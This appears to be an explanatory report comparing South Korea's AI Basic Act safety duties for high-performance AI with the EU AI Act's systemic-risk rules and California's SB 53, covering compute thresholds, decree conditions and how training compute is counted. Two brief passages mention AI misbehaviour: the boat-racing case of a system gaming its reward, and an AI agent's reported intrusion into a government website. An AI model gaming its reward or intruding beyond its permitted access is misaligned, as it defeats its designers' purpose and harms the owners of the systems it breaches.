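# South Korea's safety duties for high-performance AI compared with EU and Californian frontier rules

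## The three laws and the terms needed to compare them

Frontier AI rules are laws for the most capable AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most AI regulation applies to particular uses, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans. Frontier rules apply to the model itself or its developer, on the reasoning that one very capable model ends up in thousands of products and can do serious damage in ways nobody planned. The European Union's frontier rules began to apply in August 2025, California's on 1 January 2026 and South Korea's on 22 January 2026.

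All three laws select models at least partly by the amount of computation used to train them, and all three expect developers to manage serious risks and account for how they do it. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a news report for ZDNet Korea, placed the Korean law in a wider shift from company self-regulation to legal duty, alongside a New York law due in 2027 and legislative plans in Australia. The laws are similar in outline, but how similar they are beyond that depends on details, and most of Korea's are set outside the Act.

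### South Korea's Act and the texts beneath it

The National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust on 26 December 2024, after merging 19 bills, according to OECD (2026). The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. English-language writers use several names for it, including "AI Basic Act" and "AI Framework Act". The Korean word *gibonbeop* can mean either "basic act" or "framework act", according to the translator's note in the 2025 translation of the Act by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

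Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls South Korea's Act the world's first fully implemented horizontal AI law, meaning one set of rules for every sector. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University and one of the Act's more persistent critics. The EU's rules for frontier models, however, came first, by more than five months.

The Act leaves nearly everything technical to lower-level texts. Korean AI law has four layers:

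- The Act itself, which binds.
- The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree that took effect on the same day as the Act. It also binds, and it supplies the numbers, including the compute threshold.
- Notices, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) issues where the Act instructs it to. The one that matters for frontier models is the Safety Notice, on how to carry out the duties in Article 32. Once final, it would bind.
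- Guidelines, which MSIT publishes with its agencies. These explain and recommend, and Park points out that they do not bind the courts.

The Safety Notice remains unsettled. A first draft dates from September 2025. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes it as part of a package that also includes a draft notice on high-impact AI and two sets of guidelines. By August 2026, MSIT was consulting on another draft. In BSA (2026), a submission dated 24 August, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services treats that draft as rules that will become binding and asks MSIT to delay it until a wider review of the Act is finished. 김's mid-November account of the Korean duties relies only on the Act and the decree and mentions no notice.

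BSA wants a delay, so it has an interest in presenting the notice as weighty. But the wording of the Act supports its reading. Under Article 34, on high-impact AI, the minister publishes detailed measures and "may recommend" that companies follow them. Article 32 has no such language and provides that the minister "shall determine" the methods of implementation.

MSIT published the final version of its AI Safety Assurance Guideline on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, while the notice it was meant to explain was still a draft. According to Baker Botts, the safety guidelines in the earlier package were meant to turn the notice into methods, examples and forms. BSA complains that the August 2026 draft does not make clear how it fits with the existing guidelines. Until MSIT finalises the notice, companies have a binding duty but only non-binding instructions for carrying it out.

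### Three tracks in one Act

The Act regulates AI on three tracks, and a product can be on more than one of them.

Article 31 sets the transparency duties. Companies that offer generative or high-impact AI must tell users beforehand that the product runs on AI. Companies that offer generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, must also mark its output as AI-generated. Output that people could mistake for a real recording or photograph needs a clear notice.

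High-impact AI has its own rules in Articles 33 to 35. CSET's translation defines it as AI systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed field. The list includes:

- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities;
- health care and medical devices;
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations;
- hiring and loan assessments;
- transport, public-service decisions and the assessment of school pupils.

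The president can add fields by decree. The definition of high-impact AI does not depend on training compute. A company offering high-impact AI must run a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep records.

The safety track is Article 32, whose first criterion is training compute. The Act does not name the AI this article covers. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls it "high-performance AI", Park calls it "frontier AI", and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* calls it "large-scale advanced AI".

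A small program that ranks job applicants can be high-impact AI even if it took only an afternoon to train. A general chatbot built on a very large model may fall under Article 32 even if it doesn't operate in any listed field, and the transparency duties also apply because it generates text. If a hospital network then uses the same model to allocate care, the high-impact rules may also apply.

English-language summaries often blur these distinctions. Cooley's description of high-performance AI includes "user protection measures", but Article 32 contains none; the user-protection plan is in Article 34. The OECD's summary mentions duties for high-risk and generative AI but omits the compute-based track. The International Trade Administration correctly tells American companies to keep the high-impact and large-scale duties separate.

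### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 has three paragraphs. In Park's translation they come to this.

Paragraph 1 applies to an AI system whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. It places duties on the AI business operator, the Act's term for a company that develops AI or offers products and services using it. To keep the system safe, the operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, and set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents.

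Paragraph 2 obliges the operator to submit the results of that work to the minister of science and ICT.

Paragraph 3 requires the minister to set and publish the specific methods for the work in paragraph 1 and the information operators need to submit results under paragraph 2. Paragraph 3 is the legal basis for the Safety Notice.

That is the whole article. It does not define risk, set a deadline for submitting anything or set a schedule for reporting accidents. The operator must send the results to the minister but does not have to publish anything. The article does not distinguish between the company that trained a model and one that builds a product on it, though according to Park, MSIT's guidelines place the safety duties on developers.

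The article's only criterion is compute. The decree adds two more, based on how advanced the technology is and how much harm the system could do, and a system must meet all three. The executive has therefore narrowed the range of systems that the statute would cover on compute alone. It can also change the compute figure without going back to the National Assembly.

### What changed in July 2026

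The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but some press reports give July because they confuse the Act with its first substantial amendment. The National Assembly passed the amendment, which combined nine revision bills, on 30 December 2025, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). It was promulgated on 20 January 2026. A few of its changes, such as the reorganisation of the presidential AI council and support for specialists, took effect with the Act on 22 January, according to the Asia Business Daily. The rest needed a revised decree. The government approved the decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), and the remaining changes took effect on 21 July.

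The July changes are nearly all about promoting AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a client note from a Seoul law firm on the draft decree, goes through them:

- Public bodies must give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and an industry association confirms which products qualify.
- The state can help pay for AI services for people who have trouble getting access to them, a group that now takes in job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region.
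- Ministries can direct a state venture fund towards AI start-ups.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission.

Nothing on Shin & Kim's list affects the safety duties. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) table of contents for the amended Act likewise shows new articles on user costs and research institutes but still lists "Obligation to ensure AI safety" as Article 32. The relevant date for frontier developers is 22 January 2026, although MSIT has postponed most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

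### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models, has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The chapter has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the more capable tier, must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its facilities against cyberattack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way of meeting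 these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the systemic-risk tier. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. A large frontier developer, one with a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. No official approves the framework in advance. Smaller developers above the same compute threshold have the lighter duties of publishing a transparency report when they release a new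 model and reporting critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers inside their company, a feature 김 singles out.

### Training compute, models and systems

Computers use floating-point numbers to represent values that may be very large, very small or fractional. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation on these numbers, such as one multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal values until its output improves, and each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations used in training. It excludes inference, the computation needed each time someone uses the trained model.

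The laws use the total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with speed. Engineers rate chips in operations per second, often written "FLOPS", while lawyers write "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, a realistic order of magnitude for data-centre hardware, would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to reach 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, or about a month at the 40% or so of full speed that a large training run might manage. A slower cluster running for longer reaches the same total, and the laws treat the two alike.

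Korea and California both set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25. California's statute counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so developers cannot exclude arithmetic that their chips do in whole numbers.

A *model* is the set of values, learned in training, that turns an input into an output. A *system* is a working application built around one or more models, with parts such as an interface, filters, and connections to data and tools. BSA gives the example of a single language model used in hundreds of systems, from translation apps to chatbots. Chapter V regulates models, and in effect SB 53 does too, since it applies to developers of "frontier models".

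Article 32 applies to an "AI system", which the Act defines, in CSET's translation, as an AI-based system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptability. This term is a poor fit because the compute is used to train a model, and the same model can be used in many systems. If the duty applies to the model, its developer would assess the risks and submit results once. If it applies to the system, each product built on the model might need its own assessment and submission, including products from companies that did not train the model. BSA has asked MSIT to confirm that the duties apply to models, and describes the August 2026 draft of the Safety Notice as unclear about this.

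Park observes that the Korean rules cover AI systems in general, whereas California's cover only general-purpose models. A very large model with a narrow job, such as forecasting weather, would be outside both SB 53 and the EU's Chapter V, but it could at least pass Korea's compute test.

The three regimes also differ in their legal form and in who supervises them.

| | South Korea | European Union | California |
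|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | National statute (Article 32) and presidential decree; Safety Notice still a draft in August 2026; non-binding guidelines | Regulation that applies directly in all member states (Chapter V); voluntary Code of Practice | State statute (SB 53) |
| Trigger | At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, plus two further conditions in the decree | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
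| Who is bound | AI business operators | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| Supervisor | MSIT | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |

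## Which AI is covered

Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree contains the three conditions for the Article 32 duties. As Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) and 김 report them, a system is covered only if:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a wide and serious effect on human life, bodily safety or fundamental rights.

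These conditions appear unchanged since January 2026. MLex's summary of the July revision of the decree mentions no change to them, and 김 listed the same three in mid-November. According to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), 10^26 is the current figure, and a working group is looking at whether compute is still the right criterion.

Under the decree, AI above the compute threshold is covered only if it also meets two other conditions, neither of which is numerical. Many summaries apply only the compute threshold. Cooley, working from the draft decree, treats every system above it as high-performance AI. BSA first says that AI must fulfil all three conditions, but a page later says that any AI above 10^26 FLOP "will be considered in-scope". A company that read only the second statement would think itself covered as soon as its training run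 passed that number, without checking the other two conditions.

### Who decides the second and third conditions

*'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a news column by a Seoul lawyer, explains the Act's procedure for identifying high-impact AI. Before launch, the company must check whether its product operates in one of the listed fields. Then it considers how serious the effects are, based on how far the risk extends, how often it arises, what happens if the AI malfunctions and how much people actually intervene. A tool that corrects typing errors in CVs and one that ranks applicants are both used in hiring, but only the ranking tool in effect decides who drops out. A company that can't tell whether its product is high-impact may ask MSIT to confirm, and must attach an overview of the product and its training data. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, with extensions for complex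 cases, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*.

The Act has no procedure for confirming whether a system counts as high-performance AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents for the Act shows one article on confirmation, Article 33, and its title limits it to high-impact AI. The developer therefore first decides for itself whether its system is covered. MSIT can disagree, since Article 40 lets it demand data, investigate suspected violations and order corrections. A company that objects can presumably challenge the order in court.

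The Safety Notice may do little to clarify what counts as "most advanced" or "wide and serious". BSA's account of the August 2026 draft mentions no test for either term, and Article 32 authorises the minister only to set methods and the content of submissions. The draft does address some other questions of scope, such as modified models and how to count compute.

Which models count as "most advanced" also changes over time. A model that is among the most advanced in 2026 will probably be ordinary by 2029, although its training compute stays the same. The decree, as the law firms and 김 describe it, does not specify whether a model stops being covered by Article 32 when better ones are released. If coverage does end, a company could stop managing the risks of a model that millions of people still use.

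The third condition is nearly circular. Article 32 requires a developer to identify and assess its system's risks only if the system could do wide and serious harm, but the developer needs something very like a risk assessment to find that out. A careful company will do one and may conclude that the law covers it, while a company that never checks can say in good faith that it knows of no such risk.

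Much then depends on how likely the impact must be, and the English versions of the wording differ. Shin & Kim's note uses "is likely to have" widespread and significant impacts, and mentions only fundamental rights. BSA's version uses "pose a risk of" such an impact, and also includes life and physical safety. The Korean phrase in 김's report uses *uryeo*, a word for worry or concern, which is closer to BSA's version and sets a lower bar than "likely". On that reading, the developer of a leading general-purpose model would struggle to argue that no such concern exists.

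South Korea's human rights commission has warned more generally that the decree's lack of clarity will probably create gaps and loopholes, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

### Whether a decree may narrow the Act

The Act mentions only compute, so the two extra conditions raise a question of legal authority. Article 75 of South Korea's Constitution allows the president to issue decrees on matters that an Act specifically delegates and on matters necessary to enforce an Act. Article 32 of the Act delegates the compute level, which on a strict reading only permits the president to choose a number. A decree that also requires the technology to be the most advanced exempts systems that the National Assembly decided to cover.

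The two added conditions can reasonably be defended because the Assembly left the number entirely open. The government could have covered a similarly small group of systems by setting the compute threshold at 10^27, so arguably it may also exempt systems through a more discriminating test. But a higher number would still be a compute test, which any developer could apply from its own records. The two added conditions make coverage less certain because they require judgment, and nothing in the Act suggests that the Assembly wanted this.

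The validity of the extra conditions may never be tested in court, because they favour the companies that the law regulates, and those companies have no reason to challenge them. A challenge would more likely come from someone harmed by an exempt system, who argued in a damages case that the developer had breached a duty in the Act. Korean courts can refuse to apply a decree that conflicts with a statute. Shin & Kim, BSA and 김 all set out the three conditions without questioning their validity. Still, the added conditions seem to have a weaker legal basis than the compute figure, and the Assembly could remove the doubt by writing them into the Act.

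### The EU: a presumption that works in both directions

The EU also considers compute, capability and harm, but combines them differently. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. (The term is unrelated to Korea's "high-impact AI".) The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

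The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria it should weigh, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

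The Korean conditions are similar in content to the EU's. "Most advanced AI technology" resembles the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, and Korea's third condition resembles its definition of systemic risk, which includes foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. But the EU treats compute as evidence of capability, which the provider has to rebut. Korea covers a system only if it meets separate requirements for compute, capability and potential harm, so passing 10^26 FLOP creates no presumption about the other two. As these sources describe them, neither the Act nor the decree gives MSIT the power to cover a dangerous system below that threshold.

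The EU and Korean compute thresholds are often confused. A slide marked "Korea AISI (2025)", for South Korea's AI Safety Institute, places the EU's systemic-risk tier at 10^26 FLOP and gives GPT-4 and Gemini as examples. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* gives the correct figure, 10^25. The difference matters for models such as GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from public information that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the Korean one.

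The EU also uses a technical threshold, set in terms of compute, in Chapter V of the AI Act. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) mistakenly omits this when it contrasts Korea's technical thresholds with an EU that regulates AI by its application, in fields such as health care and recruitment. That is a fair description of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but not of Chapter V.

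### California: a fixed line and a revenue test

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers cannot exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and officials cannot designate a model below it as a frontier model.

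SB 53 then classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and respect the employee protections. The transparency report covers matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must also have a safety framework, publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, and run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

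Revenue shows which developers can afford the heavier duties, but it indicates little about danger, since a start-up and a giant could train identical models. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich group from escaping those duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. But a start-up funded by investors rather than revenue stays in the lighter tier no matter how much it spends on training.

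Neither Korea's Article 32 nor the EU's systemic-risk tier has a revenue test. Korea uses revenue to decide which foreign companies need a domestic representative, but that is a separate duty.

### Three developers compared

Suppose three developers offer general-purpose language models to users in South Korea, the EU and California. A trained its model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while B and C each used 1.2 × 10^26. B's annual revenue, including affiliates, is $50 million and C's is $5 billion. A's revenue does not affect the result.

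| | South Korea (Article 32) | European Union (systemic-risk tier) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | All duties, unless A rebuts the presumption | No duties |
| **B:** 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million | All duties, but only if the model also meets the second and third conditions | All duties, unless B rebuts the presumption | Transparency reports, incident reports and employee protections |
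| **C:** 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion | Same as B | Same as B | All duties, including a published safety framework |

A's model was trained with well over three times the EU compute threshold, but only 36% of the Korean and Californian one. In Korea, A may still be subject to the transparency and high-impact rules, but it has no duties to MSIT under Article 32, however capable the model is.

California exempts B from the safety framework and the risk summaries. Korea has no such exemption, so if B meets all three conditions, it has the same Article 32 duties as C. B's training run would cost roughly $170 million, more than three times its $50 million revenue, but investors do finance runs of this size. The estimate assumes that chips performing 10^15 operations a second run at 40% of full speed and cost $2 per chip-hour. At that speed, 1.2 × 10^26 operations take about 83 million chip-hours.

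C faces the full set of frontier duties in the EU and California. In Korea, its position depends on the second and third conditions. C's model easily meets the second if it is among the best available. C could argue that the model doesn't meet the third because its safeguards keep the risk of serious harm low. The decree, as Shin & Kim and BSA report it, leaves open whether to judge the risk before or after safeguards. In the EU, C would have to persuade the Commission with a similar argument, while in Korea it could act on its own conclusion and wait to see whether MSIT objected.

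B and C also exceed the 10^26 threshold by only 20%, so they could fall below it depending on what the rules count as training, which the three regimes treat differently.

### Whether any model qualified in January 2026

Jie reported on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for Article 32 to apply. The government had taken a similar position when it presented the draft decree in September 2025. According to Asia Business Daily, no model had reached the compute threshold by then, but the government expected some to do so soon.

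The September statement is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the Korean threshold. Developers rarely publish their compute, so these estimates rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of chips and the length of the training run, and can be very inaccurate. But Epoch's estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the threshold.

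Korean models were much further from the threshold. LG AI Research reported about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute for its 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 model, also from July 2025. That is less than 3% of the compute needed to meet the first of Article 32's conditions, and well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The January statement concerned the criteria as a whole, so it could still be correct if Grok 4 and comparable models failed the second or third condition. Grok 4 is unlikely to have failed the second, since it was among the leading models of its year. Either these models failed the third condition, or MSIT does not count a model until its developer discloses the compute. Jie reports the government's conclusion but not its reasoning. If the models failed the third condition, MSIT was reading it so strictly that a leading general-purpose chatbot raised no concern of wide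 and serious harm, and few systems would ever meet it. If MSIT waits for disclosure, a developer could delay its duties by not disclosing the compute.

Both compute figures date from 2025, and training runs have probably grown since. So the compute condition alone is likely to exclude fewer leading foreign models at the end of 2026 than when the Act took effect. 김's November account does not name any company or model that meets all three conditions.

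The threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations is a total, but it is commonly mistaken for a rate. The Stimson Center's paper, for example, describes high-performance AI as a system with a capability of 10^26 floating-point operations per second, and adds a footnote explaining FLOPs as a measure of a computer's speed. Under that reading, no system would ever qualify, because reaching the threshold would take 100 billion chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second.

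### Whether compute is a fair test of danger

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, wants the National Assembly to remove compute from Article 32. ITIF wrote about the draft decree in autumn 2025 and treated compute as the only criterion, but most of its criticism also applies to the version in force.

ITIF argues that compute measures the resources used in training and doesn't reliably predict what a model can do or what harm it will cause in use. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models may miss a powerful vision model. Developers can make a model much more capable after its main training with little extra compute, for example through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Better chips and algorithms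 also make any fixed threshold out of date.

LawAI, a research group on law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to track the rule's purpose. It takes the idea from a well-known failure in AI training. Designers wanted an AI system to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points, so it learned to collect the same bonuses again and again, crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. A compute threshold is also a proxy, since lawmakers care about dangerous capabilities but count computing operations.

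Improvements in algorithms matter most for Korea. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 5 × 10^25 next year and 2.5 × 10^25 the year after. A new model with today's frontier capabilities would fall outside Article 32 at once, but would take more than three years to fall below the EU's presumption. It is debatable whether such a model should still count as "frontier", since stronger ones would exist by then, but it could do just as much harm, and many more companies could afford to build it.

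Even so, ITIF's case against compute is weaker when compute is used as a first filter than when it is the final test. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, from the model's size and the amount of data. Capability tests need a finished model, and experts disagree about which tests to use. Because compute costs money, a threshold of 10^26 also excludes universities, hobbyists and almost all small firms without an official having to examine any of them. Compute does not determine capability, but the most capable general-purpose models have tended to be among those with the most training compute. That rough correlation may be enough for choosing which few models out of many thousands to examine more closely.

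ITIF proposes instead that the AI Safety Institute test models after deployment in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings. This would produce better evidence about real harm than any count of operations, but it would come too late for dangers that appear before or at release, and it would still need a rule for choosing what to test. Choosing by sector would bring Article 32 close to the Act's existing high-impact track and would miss harm that belongs to no sector. 김 reports that the Australian government said OpenAI had told it in September 2026 of an AI agent's intrusion into a government website. A programme that tested medical and hiring tools would have had no particular reason to look for such an intrusion.

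If compute is only a filter, the law needs a way to correct the filter's mistakes. The EU can exempt a harmless model above 10^25 FLOP and designate a dangerous one below it. California can do neither without new legislation, though SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Korea can only exempt systems, because its second and third conditions exclude those that pass the compute test without being especially advanced or dangerous. This answers part of ITIF's complaint, but the conditions don't bring in an advanced and dangerous system that used less than 10^26 FLOP. The high-impact rules cover such a system if a company offers it in a listed field. Otherwise, the government would have to lower the threshold for everyone.

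A bill in the National Assembly would fill this gap. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers introduced it on 3 August 2026. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors say the current Act has no adequate system for managing such models or the cyber threats they create. The designation power would be similar to the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but would focus more narrowly on security. The bill was one of nine introduced in about six weeks to amend the Act, and in early August all nine were still at the public-notice or committee stage.

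## How training compute is counted and who answers for a modified model

Developers estimate training compute, so whether a model near a threshold exceeds it depends on their method and on which calculations they include. The counting rules matter even more when one company trains a model and another trains it further, because each company's training may fall below the threshold on its own.

### Estimating the total

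The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, a rule of thumb that OpenAI researchers popularised in 2020. C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

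For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is developer A's total from the earlier comparison. A would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct N is therefore 37 billion, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold. CCIA, an American trade association for technology companies, cited DeepSeek-V3 in its comments on Korea's draft decree as an example of a capable model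 that Article 32 would not cover. The Article 32 threshold is about 30 times the model's training compute.

MSIT's draft guidelines of September 2025 offered three ways to measure compute, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. In ordinary engineering practice, they work roughly like this:

- A theoretical estimate uses a formula such as 6ND. The developer can make it before training starts.
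- A statistical estimate works from measurements, for example by recording the operations in a sample of training steps and scaling up to the whole run, or by comparing the model with similar ones whose compute is known.
- A hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved.

The least reliable part of a hardware estimate is the share of top speed at which the chips are assumed to have run. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training of V3. At a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, the chips could have performed at most 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the formula's 3.3 × 10^24 implies that they ran at about 34% of full speed. An official who assumed 40% would get 3.8 × 10^24, about 17% more. That gap makes no difference to DeepSeek in Korea, but it would determine whether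 a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP met the compute condition.

The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also allow formula-based and hardware-based estimates. Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. That margin is realistic, but it leaves considerable uncertainty around any threshold. An estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 with a 30% margin covers 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26.

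It isn't clear whether the final guideline of 22 January 2026 kept all three Korean methods. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes the guideline as covering how to determine whether the duties apply and to whom, but doesn't mention the methods. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), a note from a Seoul law firm, says the draft guidelines also covered when to assess the total. Because the total is cumulative, a developer that keeps training a model after release could pass 10^26 FLOP months later, and a single check at launch would miss it.

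### What counts as training

The August 2026 draft of the Safety Notice, whose wording may still change, would make part of this binding. Article 3(2), as BSA quotes it, counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Developers may then exclude computation that did not substantially help improve the AI's capabilities.

Computation from a failed training run is easy to exclude if the developer discards the result, because it contributed nothing to the final model. Small experiments are harder to classify. A developer may train dozens of trial models to find the best settings for the main run, and these improve the final model even though none of their parameters end up in it. If developer B's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP had included 2.5 × 10^25 from such experiments, excluding them would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10^25, below the Article 32 threshold.

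Safety training raises a similar problem. The English version of BSA's submission says "capabilities", but the Korean version, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), uses *seongneung*, which usually means performance. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests rarely improves its performance, so a developer could argue for leaving that computation out too. The amounts are probably small, but the clause is loose enough to allow the argument.

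Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts computation across all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first stage on general data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The EU test depends on an activity's purpose, whereas the Korean exclusion depends on results. A Korean developer planning a run near the threshold therefore can't be sure in advance what it can exclude.

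SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It doesn't mention data pre-processing or synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher official total in Korea than in California, even though the thresholds are the same.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

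The formula 6ND estimates pre-training compute well but works badly for two techniques that developers now use heavily, because much of the computation in those techniques goes into producing training material.

Synthetic data is material that one model generates to train another. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the generating model. If that model is the same size as the new one and generates all its training data, this adds about a third to the training compute (2ND on top of 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens). If the generating model is larger, producing the data can take more compute than the training. For example, when a 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens for a 40-billion-parameter model, training the new model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but generating the data takes 4 × 10^24, more than three times as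 much.

Developers also discard much of the synthetic text they generate. If the developer in this example kept only one text in ten, it would have used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to generate the full set. The developer would argue that the rejected nine-tenths made no substantial contribution, since the new model was not trained on them. MSIT could reply that choosing the best tenth is what made the data good. The passages BSA quotes from the draft don't settle this. They don't mention synthetic data, although "any training-related computation" seems broad enough to include it. A developer that buys its synthetic data from another company may be unable to count the computation, because the seller need not disclose the size of the model that generated it.

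In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the same 400-billion-parameter model attempts 10 million problems 64 times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 6.4 trillion tokens. Generating them takes about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 1.5 × 10^25. Together, these steps add more than half to the original 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

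If the developer trains only on the best quarter of the attempts, training takes 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but generating the attempts still takes 5.1 × 10^24. A developer that applied 6ND only to the tokens it trained on would miss more than half of the computation. Hardware logs would record all of it, but chips typically run well below their pre-training efficiency when generating text, so assuming 40% of full speed would overstate the total. It is also unclear whether to count the computation used to score the attempts, or to run the model's code on ordinary computers to see if it works.

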